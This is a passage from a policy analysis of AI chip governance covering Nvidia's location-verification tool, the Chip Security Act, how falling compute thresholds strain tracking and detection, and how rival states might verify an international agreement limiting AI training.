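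The evidence is also weaker for older chips. Fleet Intelligence runs on Nvidia's last three generations, but it provides cryptographic proof of identity only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. For the oldest, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, auditors have to rely more on the customer's honesty or on Nvidia's visits to customer sites, which the company says will continue.

### The Chip Security Act

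Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. The act covers the high-performance AI chips in two categories of the US export control list, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026, the same month prosecutors brought charges in the Supermicro case, Asianet Newsable reported.

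Rehman quotes the main provisions of the committee's version. They give the Commerce Department these tasks:

| Deadline | Task |
|---|---|
| One year after enactment | Require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country |
| One year after enactment | Issue a rule that BIS must be told when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, or when there is evidence of tampering |
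| Two years after enactment | Assess stronger mechanisms |
| Two years after that assessment | Decide whether to require any of them |

The original bill allowed only 180 days for each of the first two tasks. Under the committee's version, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act passes, if at all.

Besides signal checks, Commerce could accept inspections or statements from companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Act's effect will depend largely on which mechanism the department chooses. A company's own statement would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already forge, whereas signal checks or surprise inspections would give officials new evidence.

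On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Eastland reported that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the Act needed. Congress had not yet published or passed the final bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

### The dispute over location tracking

Nvidia's announcement of 30 November makes it hard to defend opponents' claim that tracking chips is technically impossible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. In November, Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track chips. They had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked for confirmation,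 according to Newsroom America. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* notes that developers had already demonstrated signal checks on H100s. But neither a demonstration nor a tool on 100,000 chips proves that the checks would withstand determined smugglers.

Hoefer (2025) expects false alarms to waste honest companies' time (*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*). The Act allows companies a reasonable time to check or repair a mechanism before reporting a failure, which should remove many trivial cases. The remaining reports could still overwhelm BIS. If the Act covered a million exported chips and one in 200 did not respond, companies would have to report 5,000 chips to BIS, which has about 540 staff for all controlled goods. Reports that group the chips by order and site would be much easier to handle.

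Hoefer also warns that tracking features would create security holes and reveal where sensitive data centres are, and that operators could disable the signals or route them through other computers. Rerouting does not defeat a signal-delay check, because it makes the reply slower. Disabling the signals stops the check, but the company would have to explain the missing reply. The security concern is harder to dismiss, since any program that communicates with an outside server gives hackers another target, and so does a central list of locations.

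Some critics fear that the Act would lead to kill switches, which would let someone disable chips remotely. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replies that the Act explicitly forbids them. But the passage it quotes only rules out reading the Act as requiring kill switches and does not ban them. Signal checks do not need a kill switch, and Nvidia's tool cannot turn chips off. But Brass and Aarne mention disabling or slowing chips as something regulators could do later, so customers have some reason to ask whether location checks will lead to further controls.

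Estimates of the cost have risen as the plans have become more detailed. In 2024 Brass and Aarne thought a system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million. Even the higher figure is less than the value of the 72 servers that Malaysian customs seized in June 2026. The IAPS estimate excludes companies' spending on installing the software and investigating missing replies. CSET calls the overall cost feasible but "non-trivial".

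The last objection is that honest companies would carry this burden while smugglers ignored the rules. The Heritage Foundation answers that companies could choose the method that suits them, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location verification would allow American companies to export more chips. Responses from honest customers' chips also shorten the list of chips that officials have to look for. If 95 per cent of the chips in a country respond from the right place, inspectors can concentrate on the other 5 per cent. At Fleet Intelligence's present coverage, almost no chips respond, so a missing response is no reason for suspicion.

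## What still works as the threshold falls

A tracking system that loses a few hundred chips a year may be accurate enough for a high threshold but useless for a lower one, and the threshold has to fall over time to keep a given capability out of reach. Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking and transfer controls to remain effective as the threshold falls, and the search for hidden chips to fail first. They are probably right about the order, but tracking has to become far more accurate with each reduction, and it doesn't cover chips bought before it began.

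### Better methods need fewer operations

Suppose the parties limit training runs to 10²⁵ FLOP because they fear the models that larger runs would produce. Two years later, better training methods and data allow a developer to build an equally capable model with 10²⁴ FLOP, so the limit no longer prevents anyone from building one.

Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares three of the lower ones. In one, the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. In the other two, it falls about threefold and fourfold a year. Mertens and colleagues found a fifty-fold fall between late 2022 and early 2025, or about fivefold a year.

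*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher figures. For each level of capability, it takes the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model, and draws a line through them. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. The paper forecasts a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. These figures measure how fast the compute needed to match an already achieved capability falls, which is the rate that matters for a threshold.

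Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. According to the paper, nobody can be more precise because few models have both a known amount of training compute and scores on the same tests, and the slope of a line fitted to so few points is very uncertain.

The table shows how some of these rates would change a limit that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, which 790 H100s can reach in a year. The last two columns show when much less hardware could train an equally capable model within a year.

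| Annual fall in compute needed | Limit after 1 year | Limit after 3 years | 16 H100s are enough after | One gaming card is enough after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | 4.5 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²³ | 4.9 years | 9.7 years |
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.7 × 10²³ | 3.5 years | 7.1 years |
| 10-fold | 10²⁴ | 10²² | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 20-fold | 5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

The last column assumes an RTX 4090 and ignores its small memory, so the real dates would be later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) treats a single consumer card as the point where governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

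The slowest rate in the table comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Its experiments suggest that much of the measured progress comes from a few changes that save more compute the larger the training run. One was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Compared with an older design, it reduced the compute needed by about 6-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, progress would slow once an agreement stopped training runs from growing, and small secret runs would gain less than large legal ones. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the results for modern models are extrapolated over five orders of magnitude.

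It would be risky to rely on such a slowdown. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* catalogued 36 improvements used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap of eight H100s could still have allowed half of them, and Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would leave clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored. Developers can also save compute by training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, the small model kept 97 per cent of the larger one's abilities and needed 3 per cent of the compute.

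The smallest cluster that inspectors need to control could also shrink abruptly. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If someone trained a dangerous model and its parameters leaked, inspectors would have to watch every cluster that could run it. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, and the 16 H100s that the draft would leave unmonitored have a combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold one. Nobody has a reliable way to verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model. Chip tracking can therefore help prevent someone from training a dangerous model, but it could do little to contain the model afterward.

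### Faster chips and distant sites

As chips get faster, less hardware is needed to reach a fixed limit on operations. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) cites a 37 per cent annual increase in performance per dollar. At that rate, the same computing power would cost about a fifth as much after five years. Scher and Thiergart report a 1.6-fold annual gain in energy efficiency, at which chips made five years later could match a 6-megawatt site using about 0.6 megawatts.

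Training across several sites affects limits on cluster size. In ordinary training, chips exchange data constantly over fast links, so developers keep them close together. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then merge the changes, which requires far less communication. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), these methods work better as models grow, and training can continue when a site drops out for a time.

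Rahman concludes from a simulation that a developer could exceed existing and proposed training limits by splitting training across sites that are each too small to report. The largest published run split this way used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the strictest proposed limit, so the results for larger runs are projections. The parties could respond by lowering the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, but Barnett warns that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

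As the threshold falls, a register of chips loses less of its effectiveness than a limit on each site. Training over slow connections wastes part of the chips' work, so the developer needs more chips and has to hide all of them from the register. Rahman counts chip tracking among the most effective countermeasures, along with rewards for informants and memory limits on unregistered hardware. He expects monitoring internet traffic to help little.

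### Why tracking should outlast the search

Koopmanschap and Barten look for each measure's "enforcement breaking point", the threshold at which it stops solving its part of the problem. Their argument runs as follows:

1. New AI chips come from a small number of plants, so inspectors can record every chip as the plant makes it.
2. Recording a chip takes the same work whether a violation requires 100,000 chips or 100. The ban on transferring it outside the regime also stays the same. Neither measure therefore has a cluster size at which it breaks.
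3. Halting production at untracked fabs works today because nobody could build a secret fab for frontier AI chips. At a lower threshold, a smaller and cruder fab would be enough, so this measure weakens.
4. Even a crude fab would be larger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips. Inspectors would therefore lose the ability to find the data centre first.
5. Small data centres need less power, cooling and staff than large ones, and look more like ordinary buildings. The search for hidden capacity is therefore the first measure to fail.

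They apply similar reasoning to monitored facilities, where inspectors watch each chip. They concede that enforcement becomes more expensive as more people gain the means to cheat, and that stealing enough chips in transit becomes easier. They do not calculate how many chips the system could lose and still work.

Barnett independently judges new chips considerably easier to track than those already sold, which supports part of this ranking. The claim that tracking has no breaking point is correct about the work each chip requires, but it leaves out the error rate the parties can tolerate.

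### How many chips the system can lose

The next table uses a round figure of 10 million H100-equivalents produced each year. It gives the loss needed to reach thresholds of different sizes, both within one year and over the five years a chip might remain in use.

| Threshold in H100-equivalents | Loss that reaches it in one year | Annual loss that reaches it in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 20,000 (0.2%) |
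| 10,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 (0.02%) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 200 (0.002%) |
| 16 | 0.00016% | 3 (0.000032%) |

In 290 days, 100,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and 1,000 can complete one of 10²⁵. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers moved the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s in 2024 and 2025, so today's controls would fail even the easiest test in the table.

The strictest threshold leaves almost no room for error. If 10 million chips each change hands five times on their way to a data centre, there are 50 million handovers, and losing one chip in about every three million handovers would bring total losses to 16. Newer chips leave even less room, because a single server with eight of Nvidia's B200s has the processing performance of 18 H100s, so losing one server would exceed the threshold.

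These percentages assume that all the lost chips end up with one holder, as they might if a government organised the diversion. At a loss rate of 1 per cent, 100,000 H100s would be lost. If 1,000 companies each obtained 100 of them, none could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in less than about eight years, but each could complete one of 10²⁴ FLOP in 290 days. Scattered losses that are tolerable under a high threshold therefore become dangerous under a low one. Scattered chips can also be combined if a buyer collects them or a group of holders trains a model together.

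The tolerable loss also depends on how quickly investigators recover missing chips. A cheat who has a year needs only 79 H100s for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. If investigators recovered every missing chip within 30 days, the cheat would need about 970 at once. A register that reveals losses within days can therefore help enforce a low threshold more than a slightly more accurate annual count. This does not help with chips whose loss nobody notices.

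Tracking remains effective under a lower threshold in that each chip takes no more work to track and each loss still leaves a last known holder to question. But a system that is good enough for a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP may not be good enough for 10²⁴, because the same number of unnoticed losses can be harmless under the first limit and enough for hundreds of violations under the second.

### Secret fabs and misused fabs

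Koopmanschap and Barten do not say at what threshold a secret fab would become practical, but an older chip gives an idea of the scale. Nvidia's V100, released in 2017, was made on a 12-nanometre process and performs 16-bit calculations at about an eighth of the H100's speed. A cheat would need about 625 V100s to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. At 42 good dies per wafer, the figure used earlier for the H100, making them would take about 15 wafers. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 150 wafers, and one of 10²⁷ about 15,000.

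At a low threshold, the obstacle is therefore the equipment rather than the volume. A fab that makes 15 wafers needs most of the same kinds of machines as one that makes 15,000, only fewer of each. It also needs memory and packaging for the dies, and engineers who can get hundreds of production steps to work together. A simpler way of making chips would remove much of this protection, but Barnett considers one unlikely in the near term because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature.

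A cheat may find it easier to misuse a declared fab than to build a secret one. A plant that makes chips for cars or phones could process 15 extra wafers without a new building or new machines. As the threshold falls, inspectors would also have to check the masks and wafer counts at older plants, which far outnumber the plants that make frontier AI chips. They could use a register of chipmaking machines to decide which plants to visit. These extra inspections would probably make fab controls expensive before secret fabs became common.

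### The chips that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten give a total of 20.2 million existing chips, with 15.7 million traced to an owner and 15 per cent placed in identified facilities. These figures need some correction. The 15 per cent is an out-of-date figure from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. The 20.2 million is a later total, and according to Epoch AI's analysis *Largest AI Data Center*, it counts H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different.

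Epoch AI has since located much more of the stock. According to its *AI data centers*, coverage rose to 26 per cent at the end of March 2026 and to 44 per cent in September. By 3 December it had reached 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Public sources are evidently enough to find a large part of the world's AI compute. But Epoch AI looks mainly for the biggest sites, whose owners often announce them, and it says that many data centres below 100 megawatts are missing.

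Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These five companies could therefore bring most of the existing stock into the register within weeks of an agreement by declaring what they own, and inspectors could then check the declarations on site.

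The difficulty is the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI did not trace to a named company. It attributed 1.12 million of them to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further research could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 29 days, and 10,000 could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in the same time.

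Inspectors may know who owns the chips and still be unable to find them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* doesn't cover where the chips are or who rents them, and its figures for China leave out smuggled chips. Its estimates rely mostly on sales, which manufacturers often record when they deliver to a server maker, before the final owner receives the chips.

Even perfect tracking of new chips would not reduce the stock of old ones. Inspectors would still have to find those chips or wait for them to wear out.

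Hidden chips wear out slowly, at a rate that is hard to predict. While training a version of Llama 3.1, Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days on 16,384 H100s, according to Rahman. That is about one failure per chip every six years of constant use. If every failure destroyed a chip, about 40 per cent of a hidden stock would survive five years of constant use. But technicians can repair many faults. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year found at an American supercomputing centre, 98 per cent would survive five years.

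Meanwhile, better methods make each surviving chip more useful to a cheat. Suppose half the hidden stock still works after five years. If the compute needed for a given capability has fallen to a third each year, it is now 1/243 of what it was, and the surviving chips can train about 120 times as many models of that capability as the whole stock could at the start. Rahman assumes that methods would still improve by 50 per cent a year under an agreement that restricted research, in which case the surviving chips could train nearly four times as many as the original stock. At this rate of wear, the hidden stock becomes less dangerous over time only if methods improve by less than about 15 per cent a year.

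Barnett therefore recommends that governments start locating stockpiles now, even if they have not decided to restrict AI. Governments could also limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large data centres instead. This would keep the untracked stock from spreading while still letting smaller companies use the chips.

### How small a site inspectors can find

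Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection limit for undisguised data centres at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts. The limit depends mainly on cooling equipment, which satellites can see. A 10-megawatt facility fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a small building with several towers stands out.

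Smaller sites lose this distinguishing feature:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Some factories and large campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings |

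Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit within a year or two. The estimate for sites above 0.1 megawatts is 10,000 to 30,000, and that excludes other businesses that use as much power around the clock. An operator can also avoid the records by generating its own electricity.

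The figure of 10 megawatts rests on a very small sample. A program that searches satellite images for data centres recognised every site above 10 megawatts in its test set and missed all four below it, which had capacities between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. The test therefore provides no evidence about sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

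The limit may also be too optimistic for some larger buildings. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says one can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI can often recognise these buildings because it knows Amazon's usual design, but that would not help it recognise a government data centre with an unfamiliar design. Epoch AI expects buildings without visible cooling to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

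Epoch AI's catalogue does not test the detection limit either, since its sites range from under 50 megawatts to more than 1,000. The biggest sites are becoming even easier to spot, as the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, but a cheat can keep its sites small.

More efficient chips would fit more computing power under the 10-megawatt limit. If efficiency improves 1.6-fold a year, a site of that size could hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents in five years, ten times as many as today. A hidden operator could benefit only by obtaining new chips. Successful tracking would leave it with old ones, which are easier to find because they use more power for the same amount of computing.

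Deliberate concealment makes all these figures less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not fully rule out hidden sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking suppliers' records, because a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. It also proposes inspecting suspect sites, but says inspectors would probably have difficulty with underwater data centres or with well-hidden sites whose staff keep the secret.

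### Which measures last

The table below applies these limits to four thresholds. It assumes that every state with relevant fabs takes part and that the parties have built the register, the handover procedure and the controlled facilities. "Costly" means a measure can still work, but only with more inspectors, wider coverage or fewer errors. The entries for new chips and fabs come from the leakage and wafer arithmetic, and those for hidden sites are mostly based on Koopmanschap and Barten. No entry covers consumer devices, which could train a forbidden model without any AI accelerators if the threshold fell far enough.

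| Measure | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring declared facilities | Works | Works | Works | Costly |
| Tracking new chips | Works | Works | Costly | Very costly; fails if one modern server disappears unnoticed |
| Transfer controls | Work | Costly | Costly | Very costly; fail if one modern server reaches a cheat |
| Fab controls | Work | Work | Costly; must include older fabs | Probably fail; three wafers of V100-class chips are enough |
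| Tracing existing chips to their owners | Costly | Costly | Fails | Fails |
| Finding undisguised sites | Works | Mostly works | Mostly fails | Fails |
| Finding concealed sites | Costly and uncertain | Mostly fails | Fails | Fails |

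## Getting rival states to trust the count

A count of chips helps enforce an agreement only if the other side believes it. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments carry out chip tracking and transfer controls properly. They acknowledge that they have not modelled how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and they leave open who would run the regime and how members would respond to a violation. They also accept that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop a regime before any technical limit does.

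A government can cheat in ways that smugglers can't. It can order a chipmaker to keep two sets of records, tell customs officers to let a shipment through and choose inspectors who will not look closely. If Beijing reported how many accelerators SMIC had made, American officials would want to know who had counted them, and Chinese officials would want to know the same about chips in data centres that the Pentagon uses.

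### Who would run the register and the inspections

The operator could be a single state, a group of states that supply chips and chipmaking equipment, or an international body like the IAEA.

| | One state | Supplier states | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Good at home and among dependent buyers, none inside a rival's plants | Good at members' plants and their customers' sites, none inside a rival's plants | Possible in every member state, including both rivals, within agreed limits |
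| Speed | Fast, since one government decides | Slower, since several governments have to agree | Slow if major members can block decisions |
| Bias | Strong, since the operator also counts its own chips | Favours suppliers over buyers | Weaker, but members still compete over staff and funding |
| If a member leaves | The system ends if the operator leaves | Serious if the member controls a step that nobody else can carry out | The others keep the records but lose access to that member's sites |

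The United States, through its export licences, comes closest today to being the single operator of a chip-tracking system. It can act quickly, as when it ordered TSMC in 2024 to stop supplying AI chips to Chinese customers. But China would be unlikely to admit American export officers to SMIC's plants, and it would have no reason to believe the United States' count of its own chips.

The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would control more of the supply chain as a group than any one of them could alone, and could together deny chips to any buyer that refused inspection. The nearest thing to such a group is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. It has 26 signatories, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Pax Silica is not binding, and Australia agreed to an AI dialogue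 with Beijing within days of signing the initiative's latest declaration. Kazakhstan has also joined a rival organisation that China launched in July 2026. Its departure would do little damage, but a supplier group that lost the Netherlands would lose its control over EUV machines.

With its members' consent, the IAEA monitors nuclear sites around the world using more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. But it could not stop North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and building nuclear weapons. A similar agency for chips would have even less time to react, because a country that left the agreement with a million H100s could reach the loosest proposed limit within a month.

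*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Scher and colleagues, combines an international body with two national inspectorates. The United States and China would at first be the only members of an Executive Council, and each could veto the decisions of the technical body that coordinates monitoring. Each would also run its own checks with help from its intelligence agencies. This arrangement is more plausible than relying on neutral staff alone, because neither government would stake its security on a count it could not repeat. The American and Soviet missile treaties also left verification to the two sides.

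The draft is weaker on challenge inspections, which are visits at short notice to a suspected site. The host has to open the site within 24 hours, and until then foreign officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. But the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so Washington or Beijing could block a visit to its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote against it, so the inspected state can't block it alone. With a council of two, a similar rule would let an inspection go ahead unless both members objected.

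The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, which is enough to follow up good leads but not to search for hidden sites. If a country had 400 buildings that might contain a hidden cluster, inspectors would need 20 years to visit them all.

Taiwan is a separate problem because TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips there, and China would object if Taiwan signed as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could admit the technical body to TSMC's plants. It would probably not admit Chinese officials, since their government claims the island. At the most important plants, China would then have to accept a count that its own inspectors could not repeat. Inspectors from a third country might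 solve this if both Beijing and Taipei accepted them.

### What Article VI would allow

Article VI of the draft covers new chips. The technical body would coordinate the tracking and production halts described earlier. The article also sets rules for trade:

| Product | Transfer to a member | Transfer to a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Approved by default, with tracking | Refused by default |
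| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the whole Executive Council agrees | Refused by default |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment for making them | No restriction | Only with the technical body's permission, and with tracking |

Advanced chips are those made with a 28-nanometre process or better, so a non-member state would need permission to buy even ordinary phone processors. It could still rent monitored AI chips in member states over the internet, although Scher and colleagues say members could forbid this too.

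The Executive Council could also cap the annual production of AI chips. Under the cap, owners could replace old chips and expand modestly, but no country could build up a large stock and then leave the agreement. This would be useful because refusing to sell a country more chips does not affect the chips it already has.

Approval by default makes ordinary business within the regime easier, but it also helps front companies in member states, so it is safe only with the ownership checks and controlled handovers described earlier.

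### Would access to chips draw states in?

Scher and colleagues count on access to chips to draw states in. This incentive is stronger for importing countries than for China. Early in 2025, CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* cited projections that Malaysia would have the world's third-largest data-centre capacity by 2026. Such a country would lose its data-centre industry by staying outside.

Recent sales support the doubts about China. The United States allows licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, but few orders have come in, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He attributed this to China's desire to build its own chips, although he thought it was probably many years behind. Smuggling and foreign rentals show that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's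 hardware, but their government, which would have to sign any agreement, seems to care more about independence.

Article VI would also leave China without the equipment it most lacks, because the United States could veto every sale of an EUV machine. Another article would restrict research into better AI chips and better ways of making them, so China would have to stop catching up while it was still behind.

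The draft does offer China a halt to American progress in AI. A Chinese government that feared losing the race, or feared the technology itself, might value that far more than H200s. But Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead, so Washington would be reluctant to agree.

China could also put pressure on the states that supply its chips. The Standard reports that China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of about 70 per cent. Supplier states that cut off its chips would therefore put their own production at risk.

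### What inspectors would learn

Even a government that meant to comply would have secrets to protect.

| Secret | Why its owner would hide it | Why inspectors need it | How to reveal less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | Competitors could estimate costs, and rivals could judge how well export controls work | Good dies and rejects must add up to all the dies made | A jointly built computer that reports only whether the totals match |
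| Customers and orders | Competitors could learn about new products | Every order needs a real buyer | Code numbers that inspectors may decode only if a count fails |
| Military and intelligence work | Rivals could learn how large a project is | The same chips could train a forbidden model | More automatic monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners |
| Data-centre sites | An enemy could use the list to choose targets | Inspectors have to find the chips | Sealed entries that inspectors open only for the sites they pick |

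A sealed record commits a company to a figure without revealing it. For each wafer, the fab combines the test record with a long random number and uses a mathematical function to turn the two into a short code. Nobody can work out the record from the code, and the fab cannot later produce a different record that fits the same code. After the fab hands over all the codes, inspectors pick some wafers. The fab then shows the full records for those wafers, and the inspectors check them against the codes and retest the wafers.

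In the earlier example of a fab with 10,000 wafers, inspectors needed to check about 320 random wafers for a 99 per cent chance of catching one particular fraud. The other 97 per cent of the records could stay sealed. Sealing protects individual orders better than it protects averages such as the fab's yield, because 320 wafers carry 19,200 dies, which is probably enough to estimate the yield to within a percentage point or so.

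Both sides also have to believe that the sample is random. Suppose they want to pick one of 100,000 chips. Each side chooses a number and hands it over sealed, and then both reveal their numbers. If the numbers are 61,204 and 75,310, they add up to 136,514, and dropping the first digit gives chip 36,514. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed to a number before seeing the other's. If a side refuses to reveal its number, the inspectors treat the check as failed.

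Each side would also distrust a device supplied by the other to read identifiers and compare totals, because the visitors' device could be used to spy and the host's could report false totals. The two sides could agree on a design and have the host build 20 copies. The visitors would pick ten at random and dismantle them, and the inspectors would use the other ten. If the host had tampered with three of the 20, the chance of at least one being dismantled would be about 90 per cent, although the visitors would still have to recognise the tampering.

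Scher and Thiergart describe a larger version of this idea, in which inspectors could rerun part of a company's declared work, without leaking it, in a data centre that all parties trust. They call this "a tall order", but think physical access can often take its place until the technology is ready. Governments that dislike intrusive inspections therefore have a reason to fund the research early.

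Rival states have shared sensitive data before. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their declared strategic weapons in a classified agreement. They also gave each other almost all the measurements that their missiles transmitted during test flights, along with the equipment to play them back.

The draft would require the technical body to pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing, so any secrets inspectors learned in a Chinese fab would reach American intelligence agencies. It would be safer not to collect the secrets at all, which is the main argument for devices that report only a match or a mismatch.

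The other provision allows less physical access to facilities that are sensitive for national security. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would probably oppose an agreement without some such exception, but a state that cheated would put its forbidden project in these facilities. If the facilities held 1 per cent of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents, they could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in less than five months. The parties could limit the danger by capping the number of chips in sensitive facilities and letting foreign inspectors count them at the gate.

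### Suspicion of hidden functions

Security features that reassure one government can alarm another. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors" in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden function that gives an outsider access or control. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology to track chips and shut them down remotely. It demanded an explanation and documents but published no technical evidence.

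Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips also had no kill switches, and shouldn't, because hackers could exploit them. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so it is hard to tell how much of the complaint was genuine fear.

Nvidia would have found it very difficult to prove its denial. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed off-switch built from blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, about a two-millionth of the number in an H100. According to the paper, the most serious threat from governments is a backdoor inserted during design, fabrication or packaging, because it would affect an entire production run. American inspectors would have the same worry about relying on security keys in Huawei's chips.

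The paper concludes that chips do not have to withstand every attack by a government, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. That standard works for chips altered after they leave the factory, because inspectors can compare them with untouched ones. It works less well for a backdoor present from the start, since every chip of that model would have it. Inspectors would need the open designs and sample checks described earlier to find it.

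An agreement could reduce suspicion by separating the functions that identify a chip from those that control it. The draft mixes the two by listing remote deactivation, which the Executive Council would control, among the possible verification methods. China would probably see this as the function it accused Nvidia of hiding, although the draft would let China veto its use.

### The case against the regime

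Opponents could accept that every count would be accurate and still reject the regime. States would have to admit foreigners to their most advanced factories and some of their most secret computers. Two governments would decide how much computing power everyone else could use, and a few supplier states would control access to the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that countries that import chips will resist this dependence and cites a warning that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse a chip register. It also notes that the IAEA works by consent and cannot shut down a nuclear plant remotely, so the comparison with nuclear inspections does not justify every control on chips.

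The United States has already tried to ration chips through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which gave 18 countries almost unrestricted access and limited most others to about 50,000 H100-equivalents each until the end of 2027, although companies could apply for more. Poland and the Baltic states were in the second group despite being NATO allies. CSIS warned that countries in this group might follow a "Third Way" and build a mid-level AI industry that did not depend on the United States. The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule, so nobody knows whether these countries would have done so.

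Partners still have reason to doubt American promises. Singapore signed Pax Silica's latest declaration in mid-November 2026, and within days a new American rule required licences for many exports of advanced chips to Singapore.

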